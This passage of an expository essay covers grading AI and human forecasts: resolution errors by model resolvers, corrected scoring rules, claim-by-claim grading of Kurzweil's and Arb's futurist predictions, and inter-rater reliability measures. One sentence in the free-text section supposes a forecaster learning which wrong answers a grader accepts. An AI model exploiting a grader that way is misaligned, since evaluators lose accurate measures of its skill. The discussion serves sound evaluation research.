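The two missed annulments and two wrong answers make an error rate of 4%, but the paper gives 4.9%. The difference comes from a statistical convention. Bosse and colleagues start from a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the check. The average of the updated estimate is then

(4 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 4.9%,

as if the expert had also checked one more right resolution and one more wrong one. Both figures are less informative than the 95% interval, which runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, or from about 24 to 147 wrong resolutions in the full set.

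The same calculation gives a rate of 3.9% for the three necessary annulments, which the paper presents as better than the historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. This is weak evidence that the generated questions were better. The upper end of the interval is 8.4%, and the generated questions were all due to resolve within about three months, whereas Metaculus also hosts questions about the distant future and notes that clear questions are harder to write the further ahead they are set.

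The errors probably aren't random either. One question asked whether the US sanctions office would add at least five names connected with Venezuela to its list under certain executive orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they relied on the absence of search results, when the answer was in a database. With this kind of mistake, obscure events that did happen get recorded as "no".

Disputed questions are harder still. Wen and colleagues asked five models to settle 259 disputed Polymarket markets and told them to use only information from before the final ruling. The models agreed with the rulings on 71% to 90% of markets, but these figures don't measure accuracy because some of the rulings were themselves contentious. Repeating the question did little to reveal where a model would disagree with the ruling. Qwen Max differed from the ruling 28 times, and in at least 18 of those cases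 it gave the same answer in all three runs.

### What wrong outcomes do to an honest forecast

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *p*. Let *a* be the false-accept rate, the chance that the resolver records "yes" when the truth is "no", and *b* the false-reject rate, the chance that it records "no" when the truth is "yes". The recorded outcome will be "yes" with probability

(1 − *b*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*).

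A proper scoring rule compares the forecast with the record, so the best number to state is the probability that the event will be recorded as having happened. If 5% of events that happen are recorded as not happening, and 5% of those that don't happen are recorded as happening, a forecaster who believes an event is 95% likely should state 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. A forecaster who is certain it will happen should state 95%.

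The table shows how much a forecaster gains, on average, by adjusting its report in this way when both error rates are 5%.

| Belief | Best report | Gain under the Brier rule | Gain under the logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68.0% | 0.0004 | 0.001 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.0020 | 0.017 |
| 99% | 94.1% | 0.0024 | 0.057 |
| 99.9% | 94.9% | 0.0025 | 0.151 |

The gain never exceeds 0.0025 under the Brier rule, so few forecasters would notice it. Under the logarithmic rule, it grows without limit as the forecaster's belief approaches certainty, so a few wrongly recorded outcomes can decide a ranking of confident forecasters.

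Meteorologists face the same problem because they check forecasts against imperfect instruments. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, identifies two consequences. Proper scoring rules reward good forecasts of the observations instead of good forecasts of the truth, so a worse forecaster of the truth can score better. Scores also vary with the quality of the observations. If the share of wrongly recorded outcomes in a test falls from 5% to 1% between two editions, the Brier penalty of a forecaster who is always certain and always right falls from 0.05 to 0.01, even though the forecaster is no better.

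*Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) notes that forecast evaluation has rarely dealt with errors in the recorded outcomes. Their earlier paper, *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (2018), proposes scores that model the error, mainly for measurements with additive or multiplicative noise.

### Correcting for known error rates

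For yes/no questions, Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a correction that borrows from machine learning with noisy labels. Let *S*(*q*, 1) and *S*(*q*, 0) be the ordinary penalties for stating *q* when the event happens and when it doesn't. The surrogate rule replaces them with

- φ(*q*, 1) = [(1 − *a*) *S*(*q*, 1) − *b* *S*(*q*, 0)] / (1 − *a* − *b*) if the record is "yes";
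- φ(*q*, 0) = [(1 − *b*) *S*(*q*, 0) − *a* *S*(*q*, 1)] / (1 − *a* − *b*) if the record is "no".

To check that it works, average over the possible records for each true outcome, using the fact that (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) − *ab* = 1 − *a* − *b*:

- if the event happened, (1 − *b*) φ(*q*, 1) + *b* φ(*q*, 0) = *S*(*q*, 1);
- if it didn't, *a* φ(*q*, 1) + (1 − *a*) φ(*q*, 0) = *S*(*q*, 0).

The expected penalty is therefore the same as it would be with perfect records, so the forecaster again does best by reporting its honest probability. With the Brier rule and error rates of 5%, a forecast of 95% gets a penalty of −0.0475 if the record is "yes" and 0.9525 if it is "no". The negative penalty compensates for the times when the forecaster is right but the record is wrong.

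The correction makes scores noisier because it multiplies the difference between the "yes" and "no" penalties by 1/(1 − *a* − *b*), which is 1.11 when *a* and *b* are both 5% and 2.5 when both are 30%. At 30%, a grader needs about six times as many questions to measure a forecaster's corrected average as precisely as the uncorrected one. The logarithmic version also needs a cap on extreme forecasts, because the reward for a recorded "yes" grows without limit as the stated probability approaches 100%.

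*Properization* (2018) describes a different repair for numerical forecasts, which adds the known measurement noise to the forecast and then scores the result against the observation using the continuous ranked probability score. The yes/no equivalent is to convert the stated *q* into (1 − *b*)*q* + *a*(1 − *q*) before applying the ordinary rule. This also makes honesty optimal and avoids negative Brier penalties, but the average score still depends on the error rates, so it doesn't solve the problem of comparing two editions of a test.

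### What the correction assumes

The surrogate rule assumes that the grader knows *a* and *b*, that they add up to less than 1, and that they don't depend on the forecaster. If they added up to 1, the record would contain no information about the truth.

Correcting scores for wrongly recorded outcomes can reward exaggeration if the grader guesses the error rates and guesses too high. Suppose a grader assumes that 5% of events that happened are recorded as not happening, and 5% the other way round, when the true figure is 2% for each. A forecaster who believes 95% then gets the best expected score by stating 98%, and one who believes 99% gets it by claiming certainty.

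The expert in the study by Bosse and colleagues found one wrong answer in each direction, which is far too few to estimate either rate, *a* or *b*. Estimating a 5% rate to within two percentage points would require checking about 450 questions whose true answer was "no" for *a*, and about 450 whose true answer was "yes" for *b*. Manual resolution took 13 minutes per question on average, so checking them all would take nearly 200 hours.

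Liu and Chen also show how to estimate the error rates without knowing any true answers, from how often two or three respondents agree. The grader only needs to know which answer is more common overall. But the method assumes that respondents make mistakes independently, and copies of one model don't. The two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third agent on at least 100. Agreement between such agents would make their error rates look lower than they are.

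The rates also vary by type of question. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4o, now an old model, answered 89.3% of Polymarket questions correctly, and cites a study that found 99.7% accuracy on sports questions. Using one pair of rates for the whole test would overcorrect the sports questions and undercorrect the others.

The assumption that resolution errors don't depend on the forecaster is most likely to fail when the same model makes the forecasts and resolves the questions. If the model underestimates how often obscure events happen, it will tend to forecast "no" and later record "no" even when the event happened, so a wrong forecast will be scored as correct. In Bosse and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score, and agents based on Gemini 3 Pro resolved most of the questions. The ranking may still be right, but using a resolver from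 a different developer would remove this doubt.

### Wrong matches have the same effect

When a model grader compares a free-text answer with the reference answer, a wrong match has the same effect as a wrong resolution. The best probability for the forecaster to state is again (1 − *b*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecaster's belief that its answer is right, *a* is the rate at which the grader accepts wrong answers, and *b* is the rate at which the grader rejects right ones.

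The correction is simpler for the free-form Brier score, 2*qc* − *q*², because that score is linear in *c*. The grader replaces *c* with

(*c* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*),

which is 1.056 for a match and −0.056 for a mismatch when both rates are 5%.

Wrong reference answers add to the problem, mostly by causing false rejections. A wrong free-text forecast will seldom match a wrong reference answer, whereas a wrong resolution on a yes/no question marks every wrong forecast as right. If 4% of reference answers are wrong and the matcher errs 5% of the time in each direction, the false-reject rate rises to about 8.6%, while the false-accept rate stays near 5%. A forecaster who is 95% sure of its answer should then state about 87%.

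For free text, the hardest assumption to defend is that the matcher's error rates are the same for every forecaster. A matcher may be nearly perfect on plain names but unreliable on long or hedged answers, and the forecaster chooses which kind to write. If a forecaster has learned which wrong answers the matcher accepts, no fixed pair of error rates can correct for that.

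## Grading long written forecasts claim by claim

Chandak and colleagues left long written forecasts out of their test, but people have graded such forecasts for years. Most were books and reports by human futurists, and the results are a good guide to what would happen if people graded an AI system's essay about the future the same way.

Graders usually pull the claims out of the text, split the compound ones, decide what each date and word means, turn expressions of confidence into probabilities, judge each claim, and then weight and add up the results. They make choices at every step, and these choices can affect the score more than the forecaster's skill does. For example, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil filled a chapter of his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* with predictions about 2009, and graders' estimates of the share that came true range from 30% to 94%.

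### Extracting and splitting claims

Counts of the predictions in the chapter differ. Kurzweil counted 108 in early 2010, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), but 147 by October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Stuart Armstrong, who later recruited volunteers to grade the predictions, divided the same material into 172 statements in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013).

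The number of claims matters because splitting a passage changes its grade. Kurzweil wrote that "intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel", and added that local roads were still mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored one out of two. If Armstrong had kept the statements together as one all-or-nothing claim, Kurzweil would have scored zero out of one. The volunteer suspected that the second statement was only trivially true, and another reader argued that it added almost nothing to the first.

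Splitting a forecast into claims can also count one mistake several times. Suppose a text makes four claims, and the last three can be true only if the first is. If the first is false, a grader who counts claims will record four mistakes when the forecaster made one. Something like this happened in 2020, when Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements from the same book about 2019. His volunteers unanimously called five of them false, but all five were about lifelike virtual encounters between people, so Kurzweil's error about one technology was counted five times.

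A grader can limit this damage by grouping claims that are true or false together and giving each group the same total weight. If a forecast contains four dependent claims that are all false and four unrelated ones that are all true, it scores 50% by claim and 80% by group. The grader can also treat the dependent claims as conditional and leave them unscored if their premise turns out to be false. Either method is defensible if the grader chooses it before looking at the outcomes.

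Some sentences should never reach the grader. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress that appeared in 2025, describes how developers train models to follow instructions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the group behind the scenario, concedes that this was already true at publication. Truisms about the future do the same harm. A forecaster with ten serious claims, half of them right, can raise its hit rate from 50% to 75% by adding ten things that everybody expects. In the 2019 exercise, the statement that volunteers rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. (Armstrong defended it, because in 1999 many people were expecting utopian changes.)

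### Dates and loose words

Many predictions have no clear deadline, or have one that the author didn't mean literally. Armstrong gave Kurzweil until 2011, two years longer than the book did, because he thought Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format. Kurzweil was more generous and counted 12 predictions as "essentially correct" because they were only a few years from coming true, which added 8 percentage points to his total.

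Vague wording causes more grading problems than vague dates. Kurzweil predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and later marked this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He also defended a prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards by counting cameras and MP3 players as portable computers. He argued that his prediction about displays that project images onto the eye was true because some such displays existed and he had never said they would be common.

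Kurzweil did say that three-dimensional chips would be common. He replied that most chips for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices were already three-dimensional. IEEE Spectrum called three-dimensional chips a niche product, citing a market survey that expected them to make up about a quarter of memory chips and 6% of other chips by 2015. The two sides largely agree on the facts but disagree about what "common" means, which research into the chip market can't settle.

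Armstrong tried to settle this by telling his volunteers to grade each prediction as a reader in 1999 would have understood it. The volunteers had to decide for themselves what words such as "many" and "routinely" meant, and were not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. A prediction counted only if somebody who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. This guards against hindsight, because a vague sentence often seems to describe exactly what happened once the reader knows the outcome. But graders can still disagree. In the 2019 exercise, they differed most over a statement that computation was "everywhere", so that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue".

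A better remedy is to write down a threshold for each vague word, such as "common means at least a quarter of new devices", before checking the facts. If the forecaster is an AI system, it is even better to ask the system what it meant before the outcome is known.

### Turning words into probabilities

Long forecasts are full of words such as "likely" and "may well", but a scoring rule needs numbers. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, described the problem in a 1964 essay. In 1951 he had helped write an intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

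Official definitions have not removed the confusion. US intelligence standards define "likely" as 55% to 80%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses the word for anything above 66%. In a 2009 study by David Budescu and colleagues, people who read sentences from IPCC reports took such words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could look up the definitions.

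How much a grader's reading of a word like "likely" affects a score depends on the number of claims. Suppose 70% of the things a forecaster calls "likely" happen. A grader who reads the word as 67.5%, the middle of the American range, will give an average Brier penalty of 0.211. One who reads it as 83%, the middle of the IPCC's range, will give 0.227. The difference is small because a reading that differs from the actual frequency by *d* adds only *d*² to the average. But on a single claim that turns out false, the penalties are 0.46 and 0.69.

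The choice matters far more when the author expresses no doubt at all. A 2002 study judged that about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a work of futurism by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, had been accurate. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) reports that Luke Muehlhauser interpreted the forecasts as claims made with 90% to 95% confidence and judged Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident. The average Brier penalty is 0.45 if each forecast is read as a 90% claim, but 0.25 if each is read as a 50% claim. Karnofsky prefers to keep the questions of accuracy and confidence apart. This is sensible for old texts, because a grader who assigns a probability the author never gave is partly scoring the grader's own guess.

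An AI system can be told to attach a numerical probability to each claim. There is evidence that this is worth doing. In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded hundreds of thousands of numerical forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to a few verbal categories and found that this made the forecasts less accurate.

### Ranges such as "20 to 40%"

A forecaster that can't settle on one probability may give a range of probabilities. (A sentence like "20 to 40% of jobs will disappear" instead gives a range for a quantity, and the forecaster still has to say how probable that range is.) We would like a scoring rule under which the forecaster does best by reporting its honest range.

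Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that no such rule exists if the forecaster knows nothing about how anyone will use the forecast. They call one report better than another only if its expected score is at least as good under every probability in the forecaster's range, and strictly better under at least one.

A rule for scoring probability ranges that never penalizes honesty must give every report the same score. A forecaster who has no idea whether an event will happen would honestly report "0 to 100%". That range includes both certainties, so for honesty to be best, this report must score at least as well as any other, whether or not the event happens. But then a forecaster whose honest range is 20 to 40% can never lose by reporting "0 to 100%" instead. The rule can avoid rewarding this only by giving both reports the same score, and the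 same argument applies to every other report.

Singh and colleagues show that a grader can give the forecaster a reason to report its range honestly by scoring a number drawn at random from that range. The grader announces in advance how it will draw the number, but draws it only after the forecaster has reported. Announcing that it will use the midpoint solves only part of the problem. The grader would then score "20 to 40%" as 30%, and the forecaster would have no reason to lie about the middle of its range. But "29 to 31%" would get the same score, so the forecaster would have no reason to be honest about the width.

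That result rests on the strong assumption that the forecaster resolves its own indecision by the same random draw. A forecaster that privately believes exactly 30% would do slightly better to say so, because if it says "20 to 40%" and the grader draws evenly from that range, its expected Brier penalty rises by 0.003. Scoring the midpoint is good enough for most tests, provided that the grader announces this in advance and doesn't treat the width of the range as evidence of honesty.

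### Why Kurzweil's grades differ so much

Armstrong's volunteers graded each statement on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine people graded the 2009 statements in random order, making 531 assessments. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, chose which statements to grade. For the 2019 statements, 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments. The table compares their results with Kurzweil's own grades and those of a blogger who graded a Wikipedia list of his predictions much more strictly.

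| Graders | Year predicted | Statements | Judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | about 24% |
| Strict blogger | 1985 onwards | 59 | 7% |

"Right" includes Kurzweil's "essentially correct" and the volunteers' "weakly true". The last two rows cover different predictions from the first four, so the 7% doesn't contradict the 42%. The predictions for 2019 were bolder and were made twice as far in advance, and the blogger's list mixed several target dates.

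The first four rows cover the same chapter, and lateness explains little of the gap between them. Kurzweil's October figure is still 78% without the "essentially correct" predictions. Undecided statements don't explain much either. Slightly more than a tenth of the volunteers' assessments were "cannot decide", and leaving those out raises 42% only to about 48%. Most of the remaining gap must come from how generously the graders interpreted the wording, along with any errors of fact on either side. Kurzweil had an obvious interest in interpreting it generously. One reader of Armstrong's results suggested that the volunteers may also be biased the other way, because they may not know that a technology already exists.

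The gap between the two groups of volunteers is harder to explain. Youtopia's volunteers chose which statements to grade, but together they covered all except one, so they can't have reached 30% by choosing the worst. Unlike the other group, they weren't told to judge each statement independently of its neighbours. They may also have been harsher graders.

In another comparison, two people graded the same predictions using much the same facts, but their different treatment of compound claims moved the result by 30 percentage points or more. Before recruiting anybody, Armstrong had graded ten randomly chosen predictions himself and found five at least partly true. A reader who graded the same ten put the figure at 10% to 20%. The reader explained that Armstrong had accepted a prediction as weakly true if most of it was sound, whereas the reader had required every part to be right. The reader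 added that Kurzweil would have done better if scored sentence by sentence.

The method of combining several people's verdicts also affects the result. In the 2019 exercise, about 12% of all assessments were "true", but averaging the verdicts on each statement and rounding to the nearest point on the scale makes only 3 of the 105 statements (3%) "true". The strict blogger considered the 12% meaningless because volunteers could skip statements. That seems too harsh, since 24 of the 34 volunteers graded every statement, and 12% fairly describes what a typical volunteer thought. The 3% is biased too, because a statement that 80% of volunteers call true and 20% call false averages 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Taking the median verdict would avoid this.

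One volunteer graded all 172 of the 2009 statements and so supplied nearly a third of the assessments. To check whether this person had swayed the result, Armstrong gave each of the nine volunteers equal weight, and the result changed very little.

### Near misses and difficulty

Kurzweil is famous for his predictions, which makes him an unusual sample. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, wanted to study people who had become famous for something else. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and paid contractors to grade the predictions it found. It also offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet entry they persuaded it to correct.

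Arb graded each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". The table gives the counts for predictions made at least 30 years ahead, and the hit rates under three ways of treating the "ambiguous or near miss" category. Karnofsky reports the first of these rates.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Middle | Middle left out | Half credit | Middle counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
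| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 45% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 34% | 28% |

Excluding the middle category gives nearly the same figure here as giving it half credit, but only because the hit rates are near 50%. A bigger problem is that the category mixes doubtful verdicts with partial successes, so nobody can tell how many of Asimov's 14 predictions in it were of each kind. A grader can reasonably exclude an ambiguous prediction, but excluding a near miss inflates the forecaster's score.

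Most of the predictions also had no dates, so Arb generally filled in the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Such a guess can change whether a prediction is graded right or wrong.

Hit rates also depend on how hard the predictions were. Arb's graders rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. Among predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24, and Heinlein 1 of 17. Heinlein's hit rate was 13 percentage points below Asimov's overall, but 42 points below on these harder predictions. Karnofsky noticed that many of Heinlein's successes were predictions that impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen.

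The people who assigned those ratings had to judge what seemed obvious decades ago while knowing what has happened since. Sorting predictions by rating also leaves few in each group. Asimov's record on difficult, dated predictions about technology was five right and one wrong, so changing a single verdict would shift his accuracy by 17 percentage points. Karnofsky disagreed when a later revision lowered the difficulty of one of Clarke's predictions from 4 to 3.

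Some graders who borrowed Arb's scales have multiplied each claim's grade by its difficulty. With grades from 0 to 2 and difficulty from 1 to 5, a truism (difficulty 1) earns 2 points, while a wild guess (difficulty 5) with a 25% chance of being right earns 2.5 on average. A wrong guess loses no points, so a forecaster can raise its score by making many wild guesses.

If the claims carry probabilities, a safer way to allow for difficulty is to fix a reference probability for each claim in advance and subtract the forecaster's Brier penalty from the reference's penalty. The forecaster can't affect the reference, so it still gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Giving 100% to a truism with a reference of 99% gains 0.0001. Giving 60% to a claim with a reference of 10% gains 0.65 if the claim comes true and loses 0.35 if it doesn't.

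The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, shows how half credit can change a ranking. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. The report counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025. The score is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partials get half credit.

A partial is a prediction that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition", such as the right event at the wrong size. Every partial was therefore wrong as written. How partials are scored hardly matters in years with few of them, but the 2025 predictions produced two hits, five partials and three misses. With half credit for partials, they scored 45%, slightly above the 44% for the 2018 predictions. With no credit for partials, they scored 20%, compared with 38% for the 2018 predictions.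 Forecasting therefore appears to have improved slightly between the two years under the first method and worsened under the second.

The authors grade their own predictions and advise readers to be suspicious of the "partial" grades. But they keep each prediction's original wording and publish a reason for every grade, so anyone can check the tally. They are also strict about deadlines. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019 and did not change the grade when chips later became central to US export controls.

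### Scoring pace instead of truth

A forecast that comes true late is wrong, but it may still be useful for seeing where things are heading. When the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 part of *AI 2027*, it estimated how fast events were progressing compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means that events are progressing as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast.

The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. A true-or-false grade counts this as a miss, but on a linear scale the score rose by about a fifth of the predicted amount. OpenAI's annual revenue, by contrast, reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

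The average pace depends on whether the grader first groups the predictions into categories. Grouping them gives 58% to 66%, depending on whether the grader uses means or medians. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The AI Futures Project prefers the category figures because it considers computing power less central to the pace of AI progress than its share of the list suggests.

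That argument is reasonable, but the choice has large consequences. An event the scenario placed two years after its start would arrive after 37 months at a 65% pace and after 29 months at an 84% pace. Fixing the weights when the scenario came out would have spared readers from wondering whether the result had influenced the weights.

One of the measurements also depends on which version of the prediction is graded. The length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. A grader has to use the published curve, because a forecaster who may correct a forecast afterwards can always improve the score.

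Another weakness of pace as a grade is that errors in opposite directions cancel out. If one quantity moves at 0.5 times its predicted speed and another at 1.5 times, the average pace is 1, although both predictions were wrong. Pace is good for updating a scenario, but to compare forecasters, a grader would have to measure how far each prediction's pace was from 1 before averaging.

### Using a language model to extract and grade

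Arb's project took about eight weeks. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* tested whether a language model could do part of the work. The test used a single newspaper article by Asimov, from which Arb's staff had taken 14 predictions. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had to extract the predictions about technology and grade them on Arb's scale.

The model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same grade as Arb, so it matched Arb on both extraction and grading for only half of the 14. Two of the four it missed were about fertility, and Spicer suspects that the model didn't classify them as technology. The other two were about space, and the model had probably merged them with similar claims. So most of the disagreement over extraction may have been about which claims were in scope and how to split them, and people disagree about those things too.

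The results are encouraging but based on very little data. With ten graded predictions, the 95% interval for agreement runs from about 35% to 93%. Spicer also adjusted the prompt several times to bring the model's grades closer to Arb's, then reported agreement on the same article, which makes the figure look better than it would on a new text. The number of predictions the model extracted varied between runs, from 12 to 17, and an older model, GPT-4o, extracted from 6 to 17. Spicer (2025) described the results as preliminary in *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*

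A later test used a scenario written in 2021 about AI progress up to 2026, whose predictions are less explicit. A human reader found 33 predictions for 2022 to 2024. OpenAI's o3-mini listed 29, of which the reader accepted 23, including two that the reader had overlooked. The model was much worse at grading predictions than at finding them. Its grades differed from the human's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, though the model had no web access and the human did.

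It merged separate predictions into one and made up deadlines, mistakes that would distort a score without anyone noticing. In one case, it gave a passage about 2024 a deadline of 2030, then graded it as though 2030 had already passed. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably be better at finding and checking facts. But a stronger model still needs to be told whether to split a sentence, how late an event can happen and still count, and what "common" means. It is safest to have the model list the claims, with a date and a threshold for each, and to freeze that list before anyone looks up what happened.

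## Measuring whether graders agree

Armstrong's two groups of volunteers gave Kurzweil different hit rates, which shows that graders can disagree. Hit rates can also hide disagreement, because two graders who each accept half the answers may have accepted opposite halves. Researchers therefore compare grades answer by answer to measure inter-rater reliability, the degree to which different graders give the same answer the same grade. They use several coefficients, and the same pair of graders can score very well on one and very badly on another.

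### Right-or-wrong grades

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. It overstates their reliability when nearly all answers deserve the same verdict. Two graders who each accept nine answers in ten at random, without reading them, will on average agree on 82% of answers (0.9² + 0.1²).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

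where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement to expect if each grader kept the same acceptance rate but gave out verdicts at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. The table shows three pairs of graders who each agree on 90 of 100 answers.

| Both accept | Only one accepts | Both reject | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 | 45 | 50% | 0.80 |
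| 85 | 10 | 5 | 82% | 0.44 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In each row, each grader accepts five of the ten disputed answers. The last two rows are among the cases in Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. The fall in kappa, which statisticians call a paradox, reflects real disagreement about which answers to reject. In the second row, each grader rejects ten answers, but only five of them are the same.

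One remedy is to report agreement separately for each verdict. In the second row, agreement on acceptances is 2 × 85 / (90 + 90), or 94%, and agreement on rejections is 2 × 5 / (10 + 10), or 50%. Those two figures are more useful than kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, a single coefficient that stays close to the raw agreement. It is 0.88 for the second row, but it is also 0.895 for the third, even though the graders never rejected the same answer there.

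Real data can be this lopsided. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared the stage at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had failed in 7,763 cases. The stages matched in 95.1% of cases, but chance would have produced 93.0%, so kappa was only 0.29. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that percentage agreement with human labels was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa across 21 model graders on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations.

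The kappa for the 97% agreement between Chandak and colleagues' two matchers also depends on how many answers were right. It would be 0.93 if each matcher accepted a third of the answers, but 0.68 if the questions were so hard that each accepted only 5%.

### Partial credit

Plain kappa treats grades of 0.5 and 0.6 as no closer than grades of 0 and 1. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty, usually the difference between the grades or its square:

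κ = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the average penalty observed and *D*ₑ is the average penalty after shuffling each grader's grades at random. Krippendorff's alpha has the same form but calculates *D*ₑ from everybody's grades pooled together, so it works with any number of graders and with missing grades.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the answers. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) distinguishes two main versions. The absolute-agreement version counts a grader's constant leniency as error, and the consistency version ignores it.

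Suppose a lenient grader gives every answer 0.2 more than a strict one.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grader | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Lenient grader | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

These ten grades produce very different coefficients:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Kappa | −0.19 |
| Weighted kappa (squared differences) | 0.80 |
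| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.80 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.83 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |
| Ordinary correlation | 1.00 |

A perfect correlation between graders is enough if the grades are only used to rank the answers. But with a pass mark of 0.5, the lenient grader passes three answers and the strict grader two. Leniency also distorts the free-form Brier score with partial credit, 2*qg* − *q*², where *q* is the stated probability and *g* is the grade. Adding 0.2 to every grade adds 0.4*q* to the score, which favours forecasters who state high probabilities, even if the same person grades everyone.

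Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both versions of the intraclass correlation when they differ, because the gap shows that some graders are systematically harsher than others. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses of AI, similarly checked three model graders. On one of its measures, alpha was only 0.42. The correlation between the graders' rankings was about as low, so they disagreed about which answers were better, not just about how generous to be.

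Weighting doesn't remove the prevalence effect. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated summaries of 28 legal issues. On one criterion they gave the same rating 78.6% of the time and were never more than one point apart, yet weighted kappa was −0.11. They had given almost everything a 4 or a 5. If they used only those two ratings, the negative kappa means they never both gave the same summary the lower one.

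### Separating severity from quality

When graders mark different answers, a low average may mean weak answers or a strict grader. The many-facet Rasch model estimates both at once. In the notation of *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), it is

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ,

where *P*ₖ is the probability that a grader gives an answer grade *k* on some criterion. The quality of the work is θ, the difficulty of the criterion is δ, the grader's severity is λ, and τₖ is the extra difficulty of moving from grade *k* − 1 to grade *k*. Suppose a grader of average severity would pass an answer on a yes/no criterion half the time. A grader whose severity is one unit higher would pass it 27% of the time, and one whose severity is one unit lower would pass it 73% of the time. Once the model has estimated λ, a forecaster no longer loses out by drawing the strict grader.

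Shared answers must link all the graders, directly or through other graders. If one grader marked only model A's forecasts and another only model B's, no calculation could separate the graders' severity from the models' skill. The basic model also assumes that all graders are equally consistent and that their severity doesn't change as they work. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls equal consistency a potentially unrealistic assumption and reviews versions that relax it. The basic model also can't describe a grader who is strict only with long answers, because it gives each grader a single severity, λ.

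Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the model to ratings from nine language models, which had scored social media comments for hate speech on a ten-item questionnaire. The language models agreed well on the item about violence, with an alpha of 0.758. But the estimated thresholds between that item's response options were out of order, which an agreement coefficient would not have revealed. The options therefore didn't work as successive steps up a scale.

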